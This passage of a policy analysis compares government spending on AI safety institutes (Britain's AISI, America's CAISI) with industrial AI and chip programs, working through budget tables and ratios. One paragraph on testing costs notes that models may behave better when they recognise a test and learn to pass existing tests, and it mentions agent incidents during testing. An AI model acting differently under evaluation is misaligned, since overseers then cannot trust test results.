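Much of this money had not been paid out by the end of August 2025. By then, according to European Commission minutes, the bank itself had approved almost €30 billion of InvestEU financing, signed contracts for €18.1 billion and paid out just over €7 billion. In the same update, a bank official said that this had mobilised €117.3 billion. Counter Balance, a group that campaigns against the bank's practices, argues in *How InvestEU Undermines The Just Transition* that InvestEU's totals rest on estimates and that there is still no full assessment of how much new investment it has caused.

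The auditors asked the Commission to stop crediting InvestEU with other programs' investment and to adjust its estimates when a project shrinks. They also recommended that future programs, but not InvestEU, count only money that has reached its final recipient. One of those programs may be the European Competitiveness Fund, which the Commission has proposed for the next long-term budget. According to a summary by EERA, a European alliance of energy researchers, the auditors have criticised that proposal too, because it does not require implementation reports or a later evaluation.

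A comparison with a safety institute should therefore leave out mobilised investment. A writer who wants to credit the government with any of it can defend counting only the investment that would not have happened otherwise, which nobody has measured for EFSI.

### Why a fair ratio can still be large

Even when calculated carefully, the cost of an industrial program will usually still be many times that of an institute. Testing mainly requires skilled staff and computing time, whereas industrial programs often pay for buildings and machines. About half of the public money in the EU's Chips Act plan, €21.9 billion, was for new kinds of chip factory. A single advanced factory can cost more than $10 billion. At IFP's figure of $350,000 a year per technical employee, $1 billion would pay for more than 2,800 testers for a year, probably far more than any institute could recruit or supervise.

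IFP's figure for a fully funded US centre, $84 million a year, is about eight times CAISI's 2026 appropriation. If an industrial program cost 100 times as much as the centre does now, fully funding the centre would reduce the ratio to about 12 to 1. Making the two budgets equal would then require giving the centre money it had no planned use for, or cutting the industrial program by more than nine-tenths.

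Buildings also last longer than the programs that pay for them. If the 5 billion crowns in the invented example bought only assets with a useful life of 20 years, the cost would be 250 million crowns per year of use, and the ratio would fall from 20 to 5. That adjustment suits factory buildings better than AI chips, which owners replace much sooner.

The main counter-argument is that testing becomes more expensive as models become more capable. An agent that works on a task for days uses more computing time than a model that answers a question, and leaves much longer logs to check. Testers need bigger simulated environments and must replace tests that models have learned to pass. They also have to supervise agents more closely, as AISI's incident on the live internet in July 2026 showed. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Testers must therefore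 create more realistic situations or study what happens inside the model, and nobody knows how much that research will cost.

These are good reasons to expect institutes' budgets to grow, but their costs would have to rise very quickly to close the gap. In the invented example, if the program's cost stayed the same and the budget the institute needed doubled every year, the two would be equal after a little more than four years. With growth of 20% a year, it would take over 16 years. Cheaper computing and AI tools that write tests and read logs would slow the increase.

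Institutes may also eventually need their own expensive facilities, such as the secure computing facility that the Federation of American Scientists proposed. Even the Federation's highest estimate for setting it up, $275 million, is less than 3% of the price of a $10 billion chip factory.

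## The United Kingdom: a safety institute funded from within the AI plan

Britain pays for its safety institute, AISI, out of the same £2 billion that funds its AI industrial program. Comparing AISI's budget with the £2 billion therefore means comparing a part with the whole. The British figures are otherwise among the easiest to work with, because the government has published AISI's budget for several years ahead.

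### AISI's budget since 2023

The £100 million of 2023 was start-up money for the taskforce that became AISI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published official yearly figures in its October 2025 research plans. It allocated AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the following four years (DSIT, 2025).

| Period | Sum | Status |
|---|---|---|
| From 2023 | £100 million | Announced as initial funding |
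| 2024 | About £50 million a year | CSIS's estimate, from unnamed sources |
| 2025/26 | £66 million | Announced by the department |
| 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60 million a year, £240 million in all | Announced by the department |
| No years given | A further £120 million | Announced in October 2026 |

AISI gives its budget per financial year as £66 million, which is the 2025/26 figure. The department planned £60 million for 2026/27, and the Associated Press's one-eighth comparison implies the same amount.

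According to a footnote in the department's table, the £240 million is meant to "maintain current operations". In cash terms, that is £24 million less than four years of funding at the 2025/26 level. If prices rise by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will be worth about £55 million in 2025/26 prices, 16% less than AISI had in 2025/26. The institute could perhaps do the same work for less if its 2025/26 spending included one-off purchases, but the footnote gives no reason for the drop.

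Most of the department's other research bodies did better. Of the nine lines in its table, only AISI and Britain's contribution to EU research programs are lower in 2029/30 than in 2025/26. The EU contribution falls partly because a temporary guarantee scheme is winding down. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that distributes most of the department's research money, gets 13% more in cash. But CaSE, a group that campaigns for British science, calculated that UKRI's budget would be broadly flat after inflation in the later years.

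The previous government had promised to hold AISI's yearly funding at its 2024/25 level until 2030. If CSIS's estimate of £50 million was about right, £60 million a year is enough to keep that promise even with 3% annual inflation. So AISI's planned budget was lower than in its best-funded year but probably higher than in 2024.

These sums are planned spending, not actual spending. Parliament still has to approve the money each year, and the department warned that its figures were a guide and might not match the final accounts. The department also kept the right to move money between years, reallocate it when a program underspends and cut work that does not deliver results.

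AISI's budget also counts as capital, because it comes from the research budget and the national accounts treat research and development as capital investment. HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) set day-to-day budgets until 2028/29 but capital budgets until 2029/30, which gave the institute an extra year of certainty. However, when the Treasury trims capital budgets, as it did in 2026, it reduces the funding that pays AISI's researchers.

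Some money for AISI's work comes from outside the government. The institute runs the Alignment Project, a grant scheme for research on making AI systems act as their developers intend. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the scheme had more than £27 million for about 60 projects after OpenAI pledged £5.6 million and Microsoft and others added support. A comparison that excludes private money from industrial programs should also exclude these contributions from AISI's budget.

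### The further £120 million

On 24 October 2026, four days before Labour chancellor John Healey's first Budget, the Treasury announced more money for AISI. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists "an additional £120 million investment" in the institute to pay for testing, research and technical standards. That is half the size of AISI's four-year allocation. The same package included larger sums for biosecurity and cyber defence.

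The Treasury did not say in its announcement which years the £120 million covers. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026), which reports on the Budget itself, gives no years either. Other items in the package have a stated period. For example, the AI Economics Institute, which will study how AI affects jobs, gets £23 million over three years, according to *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026).

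AISI's yearly budget depends heavily on the missing dates:

- Spread evenly over 2026/27 to 2029/30, the money adds £30 million a year and takes AISI to £90 million.
- Spread over the three years from April 2027, it adds £40 million and takes AISI to £100 million. Starting from the 2025/26 budget of £66 million would give £106 million, but that year is over.
- Spent entirely in 2027/28, it would triple AISI's budget to £180 million for one year and leave it at £60 million afterwards.

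An institute can use a steady increase to hire permanent staff, whereas a single large payment suits equipment and outside contracts better.

The £120 million appears to be new money for AISI, since the Treasury calls it additional and AISI already had its £240 million, but it may not be new money for the government's science budget as a whole. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) states that all the Budget's policies are fully funded, so the money has to come from tax, borrowing or savings elsewhere, and the same Budget made savings in science.

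Those savings pay for defence. Coe (2026) explains in *The Budget* that the government had already taken 1% from every department's capital budget over four years. The Budget took another 1% in each year from 2027/28 to 2029/30. The science department has since become part of a larger Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which has about £62 billion of capital over the four years. Coe estimates that it will have to find around £1 billion in savings.

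If the department spread the cuts evenly, AISI would lose about £4 million of its original £240 million, which is small compared with a £120 million increase. But ministers have not yet decided where the cuts will fall, so the institute could gain £120 million while the department that funds it loses eight times as much. Coe expects few details before next year's spending review.

### What the £2 billion pays for

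The AI Opportunities Action Plan, published in January 2025, set out how Britain should build computing capacity, support AI companies and spread the technology through the economy. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that the government provided £2 billion that June to carry out the plan in full, including £240 million for AISI. The £2 billion covers 2026/27 to 2029/30, according to Highways Magazine, so it spans the same four years as AISI's allocation.

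| Item | Sum | Share of the £2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | About £1 billion | About 50% |
| Sovereign AI Unit | Up to £500 million | Up to 25% |
| AISI | £240 million | 12% |
| TechExpert, for AI courses and doctoral students | £48 million | 2% |
| Everything else | About £210 million | About 11% |

The compute figure is approximate because Osborne Clarke describes it as about half the total. The last row is the remainder, which probably includes fellowships, scholarships and a fund to help public services adopt AI. Highways Magazine lists all three without giving separate amounts.

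Most of the compute money goes toward expanding the AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers that researchers can use without paying commercial prices. The government wants to increase its capacity twentyfold. UKRI, which will deliver part of this expansion, has up to £250 million for additional cloud computing and £36 million to upgrade DAWN, a supercomputer at the University of Cambridge. AISI has priority access to public compute, so part of this spending also supports safety. As a purely hypothetical example, if AISI used 5% of £1 billion worth of capacity, its share would be worth £50 million over four years, which is nearly its budget for one year.

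The Sovereign AI Unit works with the British Business Bank, a state-owned development bank, to support British AI companies. It launched a £500 million fund in April 2026 (Ingham, 2026, *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget*). Reeves said in *Chancellor Rachel Reeves speech at the AI Adoption Summit* that the unit had made three equity investments and given six companies access to compute. In October the government added £60 million to the fund and gave the unit another £60 million to buy research and development.

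#### Compute money outside the plan

British public spending on AI extends beyond the £2 billion. Times Higher Education's *Reeves uplifts Aria budget to £1 billion and funds AI courses* listed up to £750 million for a supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh alongside the £2 billion, apparently as separate money. The machine will serve scientists in all UK universities, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, so only part of its cost is AI spending. The government also set aside £1.9 billion for digital projects across departments, some of it for AI tools in public services.

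The UK's 2026 AI Hardware Plan is worth £1.1 billion. The government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* describes £750 million of this as funding for a national AI supercomputer. About £400 million would buy advanced AI chips, including £150 million promised in advance to start-ups and British companies with new designs. The government commits to buy before the chips are ready, which gives young companies a customer they can show to investors.

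The two £750 million sums may refer to the same machine. Their descriptions differ, which suggests two machines, but adding the sums without checking could count the same £750 million twice.

The government's March 2026 announcement contains a clearer overlap. Public Sector Executive's *Chancellor unveils record investment to secure UK’s position as AI world leader* reported a "record" £2.5 billion package for AI and quantum technologies. A ministerial statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 17th March 2026* lists £500 million for the Sovereign AI Unit and up to £2 billion for quantum technologies over a decade, which together make £2.5 billion. The £500 million was already in the Action Plan's budget, and quantum computing is a different technology. On this reading, the announcement contained no new AI money, and adding its £2.5 billion to the earlier £2 billion would overstate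 AI funding at £4.5 billion.

### Safety's share of the total

AISI's £240 million is 12% of the Action Plan's £2 billion, which leaves £1.76 billion for everything else. Over four years, that is £60 million a year for AISI and £440 million a year for the rest of the plan, a ratio of 7.3 to 1 in favor of the rest. Dividing the full £2 billion by AISI's budget gives 8.3 to 1 because the £2 billion includes AISI's budget.

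The calculation treats all £1.76 billion as permanently spent. However, the Sovereign AI Unit's shares could keep their value. In the extreme case where the entire £500 million did so, the rest of the plan would cost £1.26 billion and the ratio would fall to 5.3 to 1. Young AI companies often fail, so the true ratio is probably closer to 7.3 to 1.

AISI gets a far smaller share of the department's whole research budget, at 0.4% of £58.5 billion over the four years. This percentage is a poor guide to how ministers weigh safety against industry, since most of the money goes to universities, space, weather forecasting and other work with no particular connection to AI. But AISI's share is small enough that the government could double it without noticeably affecting the rest of British science.

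AISI is also the only AI body with its own line in the department's table. Much of the compute money is included in UKRI's £38.6 billion, and the department had not yet allocated about £3.1 billion of the research budget when it published the table. Readers therefore have to piece together the industrial figure from press releases.

UKRI has committed £1.6 billion to AI from 2026 to 2030, its largest single area of investment. AISI's £240 million is equivalent to 15% of that sum but is not part of it. The two budgets have different purposes, but UKRI's is not purely industrial, which makes safety and industrial spending harder to compare. UKRI's priorities include "responsible and trustworthy AI", and some of its fellows work on regulation and safety.

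UKRI's £1.6 billion and the Action Plan's £2 billion add up to £3.6 billion, of which AISI receives 6.7%. That total is probably too high, because some money may be counted twice. According to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*, the £1.6 billion includes work that UKRI carries out for the science department, which also received the Action Plan's money. For example, up to £250 million of UKRI's money is for cloud computing to expand the AI Research Resource, which the Action Plan funds.

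But if UKRI handles neither AISI's £240 million nor the Sovereign AI Unit's £500 million, its AI budget can overlap with the Action Plan by at most £1.26 billion, and at least £340 million of that budget must lie outside the plan. The combined total is then between £2.34 billion and £3.6 billion, and AISI's share of it is between 6.7% and 10.3%.

| AISI's £240 million measured against | Sum | AISI as a percentage |
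|---|---|---|
| The Action Plan | £2 billion | 12% |
| UKRI's AI budget, which does not include AISI | £1.6 billion | 15% |
| Both, with the largest possible overlap | £2.34 billion | 10.3% |
| Both, with no overlap | £3.6 billion | 6.7% |
| The Action Plan and the Hardware Plan, with no overlap | £3.1 billion | 7.7% |
| The department's research budget | £58.5 billion | 0.4% |

AISI's four-year allocation is a much smaller percentage of private pledges. During President Trump's state visit in September 2025, the government announced that American technology companies would invest £31 billion in Britain, mainly in AI infrastructure. Microsoft pledged £22 billion of this. AISI's allocation is 0.8% of the £31 billion total. The companies will own the data centres and can change their plans, so this percentage doesn't show how the government divides its own money.

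#### The 12% after October 2026

The October money raises AISI's share, but by how much depends on its dates and on what else one adds to the total.

| Assumption about the £120 million | AISI | Total | AISI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | £240 million | £2,000 million | 12% |
| New money, all spent by March 2030 | £360 million | £2,120 million | 17% |
| Taken from other parts of the Action Plan | £360 million | £2,000 million | 18% |
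| New money, spread over five years from April 2027 | £312 million | £2,072 million | 15% |
| New money, plus the package's items for industry, skills and jobs | £360 million | £2,326 million | 15.5% |
| New money, plus the package's entire £621 million | £360 million | £2,621 million | 14% |

The third case is possible, but the Treasury's announcement does not directly support it. In the fourth, only £72 million of the new money falls within the Action Plan's four years. The fifth adds the £206 million of listed non-security items, such as the Sovereign AI Unit's new money and a chip design academy. It is probably the fairest comparison, because it updates both the numerator and the denominator of the original 12%, but it assumes that the whole package falls within the four years, which the government has not confirmed.

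The last case gives the lowest share of the new calculations because its total includes money for biosecurity and cyber defence. Spending on protection against AI therefore makes safety look smaller. Measuring all security spending would require moving those sums to AISI's side of the comparison.

All five calculations that include the new money put AISI's share above 12%, so its share rose in October by any of these measures. A broader definition of the industrial program could still reverse that. If the £1.1 billion Hardware Plan were added to the second case, AISI's share would be about 11%.

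### What ministers and critics say about the balance

Ministers have mostly denied that safety and growth compete. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* lists global leadership on AI safety, through the institute, among the "crucial prerequisites" for making the most of the technology. A month later, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said in a written statement that none of the plan's benefits were possible "unless we can mitigate the risks that AI presents" (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). A minister repeated the statement in the House of Lords.

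Calling safety a prerequisite explains why the institute belongs in the plan, but not how much to spend on it. A minister could make the same claim with a budget of £24 million or £2.4 billion.

Ministers' speeches have changed emphasis with events and with the government. Rachel Reeves, Healey's predecessor, aimed for the fastest AI adoption in the G7. The UK government's *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic big choices* previewed a speech in which she would warn against leaving the technology to other countries or to the market alone. A technology secretary in the same government rejected calls for a pause in AI development as "a double betrayal" of British talent and interests, according to Caithness Business' *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*. She named AISI and Sovereign AI as examples of a government prepared to work in new ways.

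By October 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had been involved in security incidents during testing, and Hürriyet Daily News described growing pressure on governments to act. Koopman reported that Healey, in his Budget speech, called AI the area where the country most clearly needs the state to act. The Treasury also kept the older argument that the economic benefits depend on protection against cyber and biological threats.

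Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, made the fullest case for spending on an expert institution in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). He compared AISI's role to that of the factory inspectors Britain first appointed in 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in mills, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The first four inspectors were too few for thousands of mills, but Narayan argued they established that a government needs institutions with deep expertise as well as laws.

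The comparison supports a larger AISI, since four inspectors were plainly not enough. But the inspectors of 1833 had laws to enforce, whereas Britain has no rules for frontier models as of 2026, and AISI's skilled testers depend on companies' goodwill for access to the models. Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary", and the government is considering changes to a cyber security bill that would cover serious AI incidents and near misses.

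AISI's tasks are growing. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says the institute is testing the latest generation of models and working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. Narayan also wants it to help shape international technical standards. It would have been hard to cover all this with a budget designed to maintain 2025 operations, which is perhaps the best argument for the October increase.

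Osborne Clarke called AISI "another winner" of the 2025 spending review, although its yearly budget was about to fall. RUSI had earlier found that safety no longer featured prominently in the plan's text. Both descriptions are defensible. AISI's share of twelve per cent is substantial for a body that builds no data centres, and about six times the share that Canada's institute received in the Canadian plan of 2024. But the government planned a twentyfold increase in public compute while keeping the budget for testing flat.

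That contrast is weaker than it looks, because newer chips do more work per pound, so twenty times the capacity does not need twenty times the money. Public supercomputers also do not produce most of the models that AISI worries about. A stronger objection to the flat budget is that frontier developers' models were becoming more capable every few months, while the government planned for AISI to test them until 2030 with less money than it had in 2025/26.

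Tarek Nseir, co-founder of the company Valliance, welcomed the October package's attention to safety but told City AM that businesses needed clearer guidance, which a larger testing budget would provide only indirectly. Science funders are worried because Jonathan Reynolds, the secretary of state for the new department, told MPs in October that part of the defence package had to come from the former science department's budget. Coe concluded that the record research settlement of 2025 was now under threat. UKRI receives most of the department's capital, so it may bear most of the cuts. If they reduced UKRI's £1.6 billion for AI, AISI's budget would be larger relative to that funding even if the institute's work did not change.

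## The United States: a yearly appropriation beside the CHIPS Act and the Genesis Mission

Britain has planned its safety institute's budget up to 2030. Congress sets the budget of the American centre, CAISI, one year at a time, and in early December 2026 the centre had money only until the 11th. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, by contrast, provided five years of semiconductor subsidies. The Genesis Mission, which applies AI to scientific research, began with a presidential order and draws on the budgets of many agencies.

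### CAISI's money, year by year

NIST's budget tables do not list CAISI separately. CAISI's funding is part of the agency's AI line, so figures for the centre come from the explanations that Congress and NIST attach to that line.

| Fiscal year | Sum | What it was for | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $10 million | Setting up the institute | Enacted |
| 2025 | $65 million | The Commerce Department's AI work as a whole | Proposed |
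| 2026 | Up to $10 million | CAISI | Enacted |
| 2027 | $27 million or $28 million | CAISI | Proposed |
| 2027, to 11 December 2026 | About $2 million, at the 2026 rate | CAISI | Enacted, as a stopgap |

The $65 million request covered more than the institute, and Congress did not provide it. Congress passed no regular bill for the department that year and instead extended the previous year's funding. All of NIST's AI work received $51 million for fiscal year 2025, according to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, but the agency committed only $38.2 million to salaries, contracts and other costs. The remaining $12.8 million is more than CAISI's yearly budget. NIST had 81 AI posts but the equivalent of only 67 full-time staff, in a year when the administration was firing recently hired employees. The agency was struggling to use the money it had, so more would not have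 helped much.

For 2026, Congress instructed NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, including "up to" $10 million to expand its work through CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. The $10 million is a maximum, so NIST could have given the centre $6 million and still complied. The instructions appear in a statement accompanying the act, and the act directs agencies to follow that statement.

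CAISI also learned its budget late, when almost a third of the fiscal year had passed. The year began on 1 October 2025, but the House passed the final bill on 8 January and the Senate on 15 January, after the longest government shutdown on record. The president signed it on 23 January, according to *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)* by the budget newsletter fedbudgetguy.

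### The request for 2027

In April 2026 President Trump asked Congress to more than double the centre's budget. NIST's submission raises it from $11 million to $27 million, while *NIST Budget Update*, by NIST budget officials Gates and Szakal (2026), raises it from the same base to $28 million.

The extra million is probably an inflation adjustment. NIST's whole AI line would grow by $17 million, from $56 million to $73 million. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) splits the increase into $16.053 million for CAISI and $947,000 of adjustments to the existing AI budget. Gates and Szakal seem to have credited CAISI with both, so the lower total is the better one to use.

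The centre's existing base is $11 million, and by coincidence so is the part of the increase that would pay for rapid testing of new models. The other $5 million of the increase would pay for research and for publishing evaluations. The committee's paper calls the testing money a "base", which could lead a reader to count it twice.

NIST wants to use the increase to create 34 posts, including positions for AI researchers, evaluation scientists and two specialists in offensive cyber operations. Salaries for the technical posts range from about $144,000 to $169,000. Since recruitment takes time, NIST budgeted for the equivalent of 25 full-time staff in the first year. Their pay and benefits would cost $5.1 million, about a third of the increase. Most of the rest would go to research contracts, outside services, utilities and equipment.

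The equipment budget would grow by $1.8 million. At an assumed $30,000 per advanced AI chip, that would buy about 60 chips, fewer than half of the 128 in the smallest secure cluster that the Federation of American Scientists thought necessary. CAISI would still have to rent computing power or borrow it from other agencies and the companies whose models it tests.

NIST also attached a target to the money, the number of evaluation reports on frontier models that it would publish each year:

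| Fiscal year | With the increase | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8 | 4 |
| 2028 | 10 | 4 |
| 2029 to 2031 | 12 a year | 5 a year |

An extra $16 million in 2027 would thus produce four more reports, at $4 million each. This calculation understates the centre's output, because its staff also write standards, build reusable tests and do work for other agencies that may never be published.

The increase for CAISI is the only program increase in NIST's budget request. The president proposed cutting NIST from $1.85 billion to $854 million. Much of the cut comes from removing local projects that members of Congress had added for one year, but the budget would shrink by 28% even excluding them. Against their inflation-adjusted bases, quantum research would lose $29.5 million and biotechnology $20.4 million. CAISI relies on NIST for buildings, recruitment and contracting, so a larger budget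 for the centre could come with weaker support from NIST.

### What Congress has done with it

The House Appropriations Committee approved its fiscal 2027 bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The bill would give NIST's laboratories, which include CAISI, $725 million. The committee's Democrats say this is $119 million less than in 2026. In *House Republicans Propose Cutting Science Budgets, but by Less than Trump*, McKenzie (2026) found that the House's cuts to science were generally much smaller than those the president proposed. NIST's laboratories were an exception, as the House proposed about $4 million less for them than he requested.

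The Senate moved much later, with a committee draft bill dated 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year. In its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee expresses support for AI research at NIST and other agencies. The Senate kept funding for most civilian research close to 2026 levels, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

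These totals are a poor guide to CAISI's funding. The proposed increase equals about 2% of the House figure for NIST's laboratories, so either chamber could grant or refuse it without visibly changing the total. Even with a flat NIST budget, CAISI's funding could grow substantially if another laboratory lost $16 million. Negotiators will probably set the final amount in an accompanying statement like the one that set the $10 million for 2026.

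Until they do, the government runs on a stopgap law, called a continuing resolution, which expires on 11 December. Such laws normally hold agencies to the previous year's rate of spending and forbid new projects. A stopgap bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee would require agencies to take "only the most limited funding action" needed to continue existing work. At $10 million a year, the 72 days from 1 October to 11 December come to about $2 million.

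Negotiations were still unresolved in late November. Congress could pass a full-year law, extend the stopgap or let funding lapse. A lapse would probably force most of the centre's staff to stop work. NIST would now find it hard to use even a generous deal in full, because its staffing plan assumes the new posts are filled for about three-quarters of the year. If the president signed a law on 23 January again, only a little over two-thirds of the year would remain, and NIST would still have to advertise the jobs.

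### A centre without a law of its own

CAISI, which has had three names in three years, exists at the discretion of the commerce secretary. No statute establishes it, so the secretary can rename it, change its tasks or close it, as long as the money goes where Congress directed.

A bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would write the federal AI security center into law. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026 (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). It would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, a total of $120 million. The authorization does not itself provide any money. The yearly amount is $7 million less than the president had requested for 2027 two months earlier.

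Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient" for the number of tasks the bill gives the centre. He proposed raising it to $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment, saying nobody yet knew the right amount. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured an increase but did not want a dispute over it to endanger the bill. Obernolte withdrew another amendment that would have removed a limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire. That limit also matters, because even a fully funded centre would have to spend more of its budget on contractors.

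The $100 million is more than IFP's $84 million estimate for a fully funded centre, but the bill's $20 million is less than its $26 million estimate for a basic one. Obernolte is also working with a Democrat, Lori Trahan, on a broader draft law that would combine a permanent CAISI with limits on state AI laws. This could make a vote on the centre more likely, or tie the centre to one of the most contested questions in American AI policy.

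### Changes that no budget figure shows

The centre's budget was the same in January and November 2026, although its leadership changed repeatedly. In April the Commerce Department hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Arvind Raman, whom the Senate had confirmed as head of NIST in May, took over as acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). He still held both jobs in November.

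Control of CAISI was moving towards the White House in the same months. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move there. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre.

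Three people are a significant loss to an organisation this small. IFP estimates that each technical employee costs $350,000 a year, so $10 million pays for about 28 people. Kratsios's office is smaller still, with a budget of $8 million. If the officials stay on the Commerce Department's payroll after they move, the budget tables will not change.

ABC News reported in November that some critics fear political appointees could now soften or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money. Both could be right, since the centre may gain funding and lose some of its independence.

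The centre had also stopped publishing its reports on AI models by August, when members of Congress began asking why. This is a problem for the 2027 request, because NIST promised to publish eight reports in return for the money. By NIST's own measure, four reports a year without the increase would be a better result than none with it. Outsiders also cannot check the work of a centre that shares its test results only with officials, though its testing may still make the public safer.

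### What the CHIPS Act contains

Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act in the summer of 2022, mainly to bring chip manufacturing back to the United States. A shortage had stopped car factories during the pandemic, and most advanced chips came from Taiwan, which China claims. Unlike most American laws that set science budgets, the act provided money, $52.7 billion, as well as permission to spend it.

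| Part | Sum | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing incentives | $39 billion | Grants, and the expected cost of loans and guarantees |
| Commerce Department research | $11 billion | Research centres, packaging technology and measurement |
| Defence, international and workforce funds | $2.7 billion | Mostly grants and contracts |
| Investment tax credit | No fixed sum | Lost tax revenue, on top of the $52.7 billion |

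The CHIPS Act let the Commerce Department use up to $6 billion of the $39 billion to cover the expected cost of loans and guarantees with a face value of up to $75 billion. Adding the $75 billion to the $39 billion would count the same support twice and nearly triple the total.

The tax credit originally returned 25% of what a company invested in a chip factory. The Congressional Budget Office expected it to cost about $24 billion over ten years. In July 2025 Congress raised the rate to 35% for facilities that enter service after 2025. The original estimate and the manufacturing incentives total about $63 billion, but the true figure is likely higher.

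NIST administers the Commerce Department's part of the CHIPS program, so the same agency runs the chip subsidies and CAISI, though from separate accounts. The $854 million requested for NIST in 2027 does not include the CHIPS money because the 2022 law had already provided it in yearly portions through fiscal year 2026. The manufacturing portions were $19 billion in the first year and $5 billion in each of the next four.

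### Slow payments and government shares

Before it could award CHIPS Act money, the Commerce Department had to write rules, invite applications and negotiate a contract for each factory. It completed its first manufacturing award, to the Minnesota chipmaker Polar Semiconductor, in September 2024, more than two years after the act became law. Larger awards followed quickly as the Biden administration neared its end.

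Companies then received the money in instalments. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had received $1.5 billion of its $6.6 billion award by the end of 2024, and Intel had received $2.2 billion of its $7.9 billion by January 2025. Together, that was $3.7 billion, less than a tenth of the $39 billion. By then, CAISI's predecessor had held its first $10 million for most of a year, so the gap in money spent was far smaller than the gap in enacted sums.

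The Trump administration then agreed to convert the unpaid part of the largest award into stock. Under the August 2025 deal, the government would buy 433.3 million new Intel shares, about 10% of the company, for $8.9 billion, or $20.47 each. Of that money, $5.7 billion was grant money that Intel had not yet received, and $3.2 billion came from a related program to make chips for the military. The $2.2 billion already paid to Intel remained a grant.

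Under the agreement, taxpayers may get the money back when the government sells its shares, which a grant would not have allowed. Intel received the $5.7 billion within days and no longer had to reach most of the original milestones. Supporters considered the deal fairer to taxpayers, who would share in any profit. Critics objected that the government had given up its main way to make Intel build the factories, and had become a part-owner of a company that it also regulates and buys from.

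In December 2025 the department took the same approach with xLight, a start-up that develops lasers for making chips, signing a preliminary agreement to invest up to $150 million in return for shares. It also took back billions of dollars from Natcast, the non-profit that was to run the main research centre under the act. NIST's proposed organisation chart for 2027 includes an executive director of "Semiconductor Investment and Innovation".

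The shares make little difference to the comparison with CAISI. Even if the whole $8.9 billion came out of the $39 billion and the government recovered all of it, the manufacturing incentives would still cost $30.1 billion, and CAISI's $10 million would equal 0.033% of that instead of 0.026%.

### How much of it is AI spending

The CHIPS Act does not divide its subsidies between AI chips and other chips. In many cases they can't be divided, because the same factory makes both.

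Texas Instruments ($1.6 billion) and GlobalFoundries ($1.5 billion) mostly make chips for cars, industrial machines, phones and military equipment. By contrast, the South Korean company SK hynix received up to $458 million for an Indiana plant that will package the high-speed memory AI processors need. TSMC's Arizona factories make AI processors for Nvidia and phone chips for Apple. Intel, Micron and Samsung supply both AI data centres and ordinary computers.

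The full awards to TSMC and SK hynix alone total about $7.1 billion, or 18% of the $39 billion. Adding Intel, Micron and Samsung brings the total to about $26 billion, or 66%, which is certainly too high because much of what these companies make is unrelated to AI. TSMC said that AI accelerators, the specialised chips for training and running models, brought in a high-teens percentage of its revenue in 2025. One-fifth is therefore a reasonable working assumption for AI's share, though the evidence is thin.

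One-fifth overstates how much legislators meant to spend on AI. Congress passed the act months before the release of ChatGPT, and its sponsors talked mostly about supply chains, jobs and China. But one-fifth may understate what the subsidies will eventually produce for AI, because the factories will operate for decades and AI's share of the chip market has been growing. Intended spending is the better measure for showing a government's priorities, and eventual output is the better one for studying the supply of compute.

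### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order required the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories in a single platform where researchers could train AI models and use AI agents to help run experiments. It set deadlines for choosing scientific problems, listing the available computers and demonstrating a first result, but provided no money.

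Congress had already approved some related funding, however. The tax and spending law of July 2025 gave the Energy Department $150 million, available until 30 September 2026, to prepare its scientific data for AI and develop models with industry. The law predates the Genesis Mission by more than four months and does not mention it, but the purposes of this funding closely match two of the mission's first projects, a shared cloud service for scientists and a group of laboratories that builds AI models for science.

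In December 2025 the department announced more than $320 million for the mission's first projects. In 2026 it invited researchers to apply for another $293 million. The White House announced its total of more than $5 billion in July. These sums may overlap, so adding them could count some money twice.

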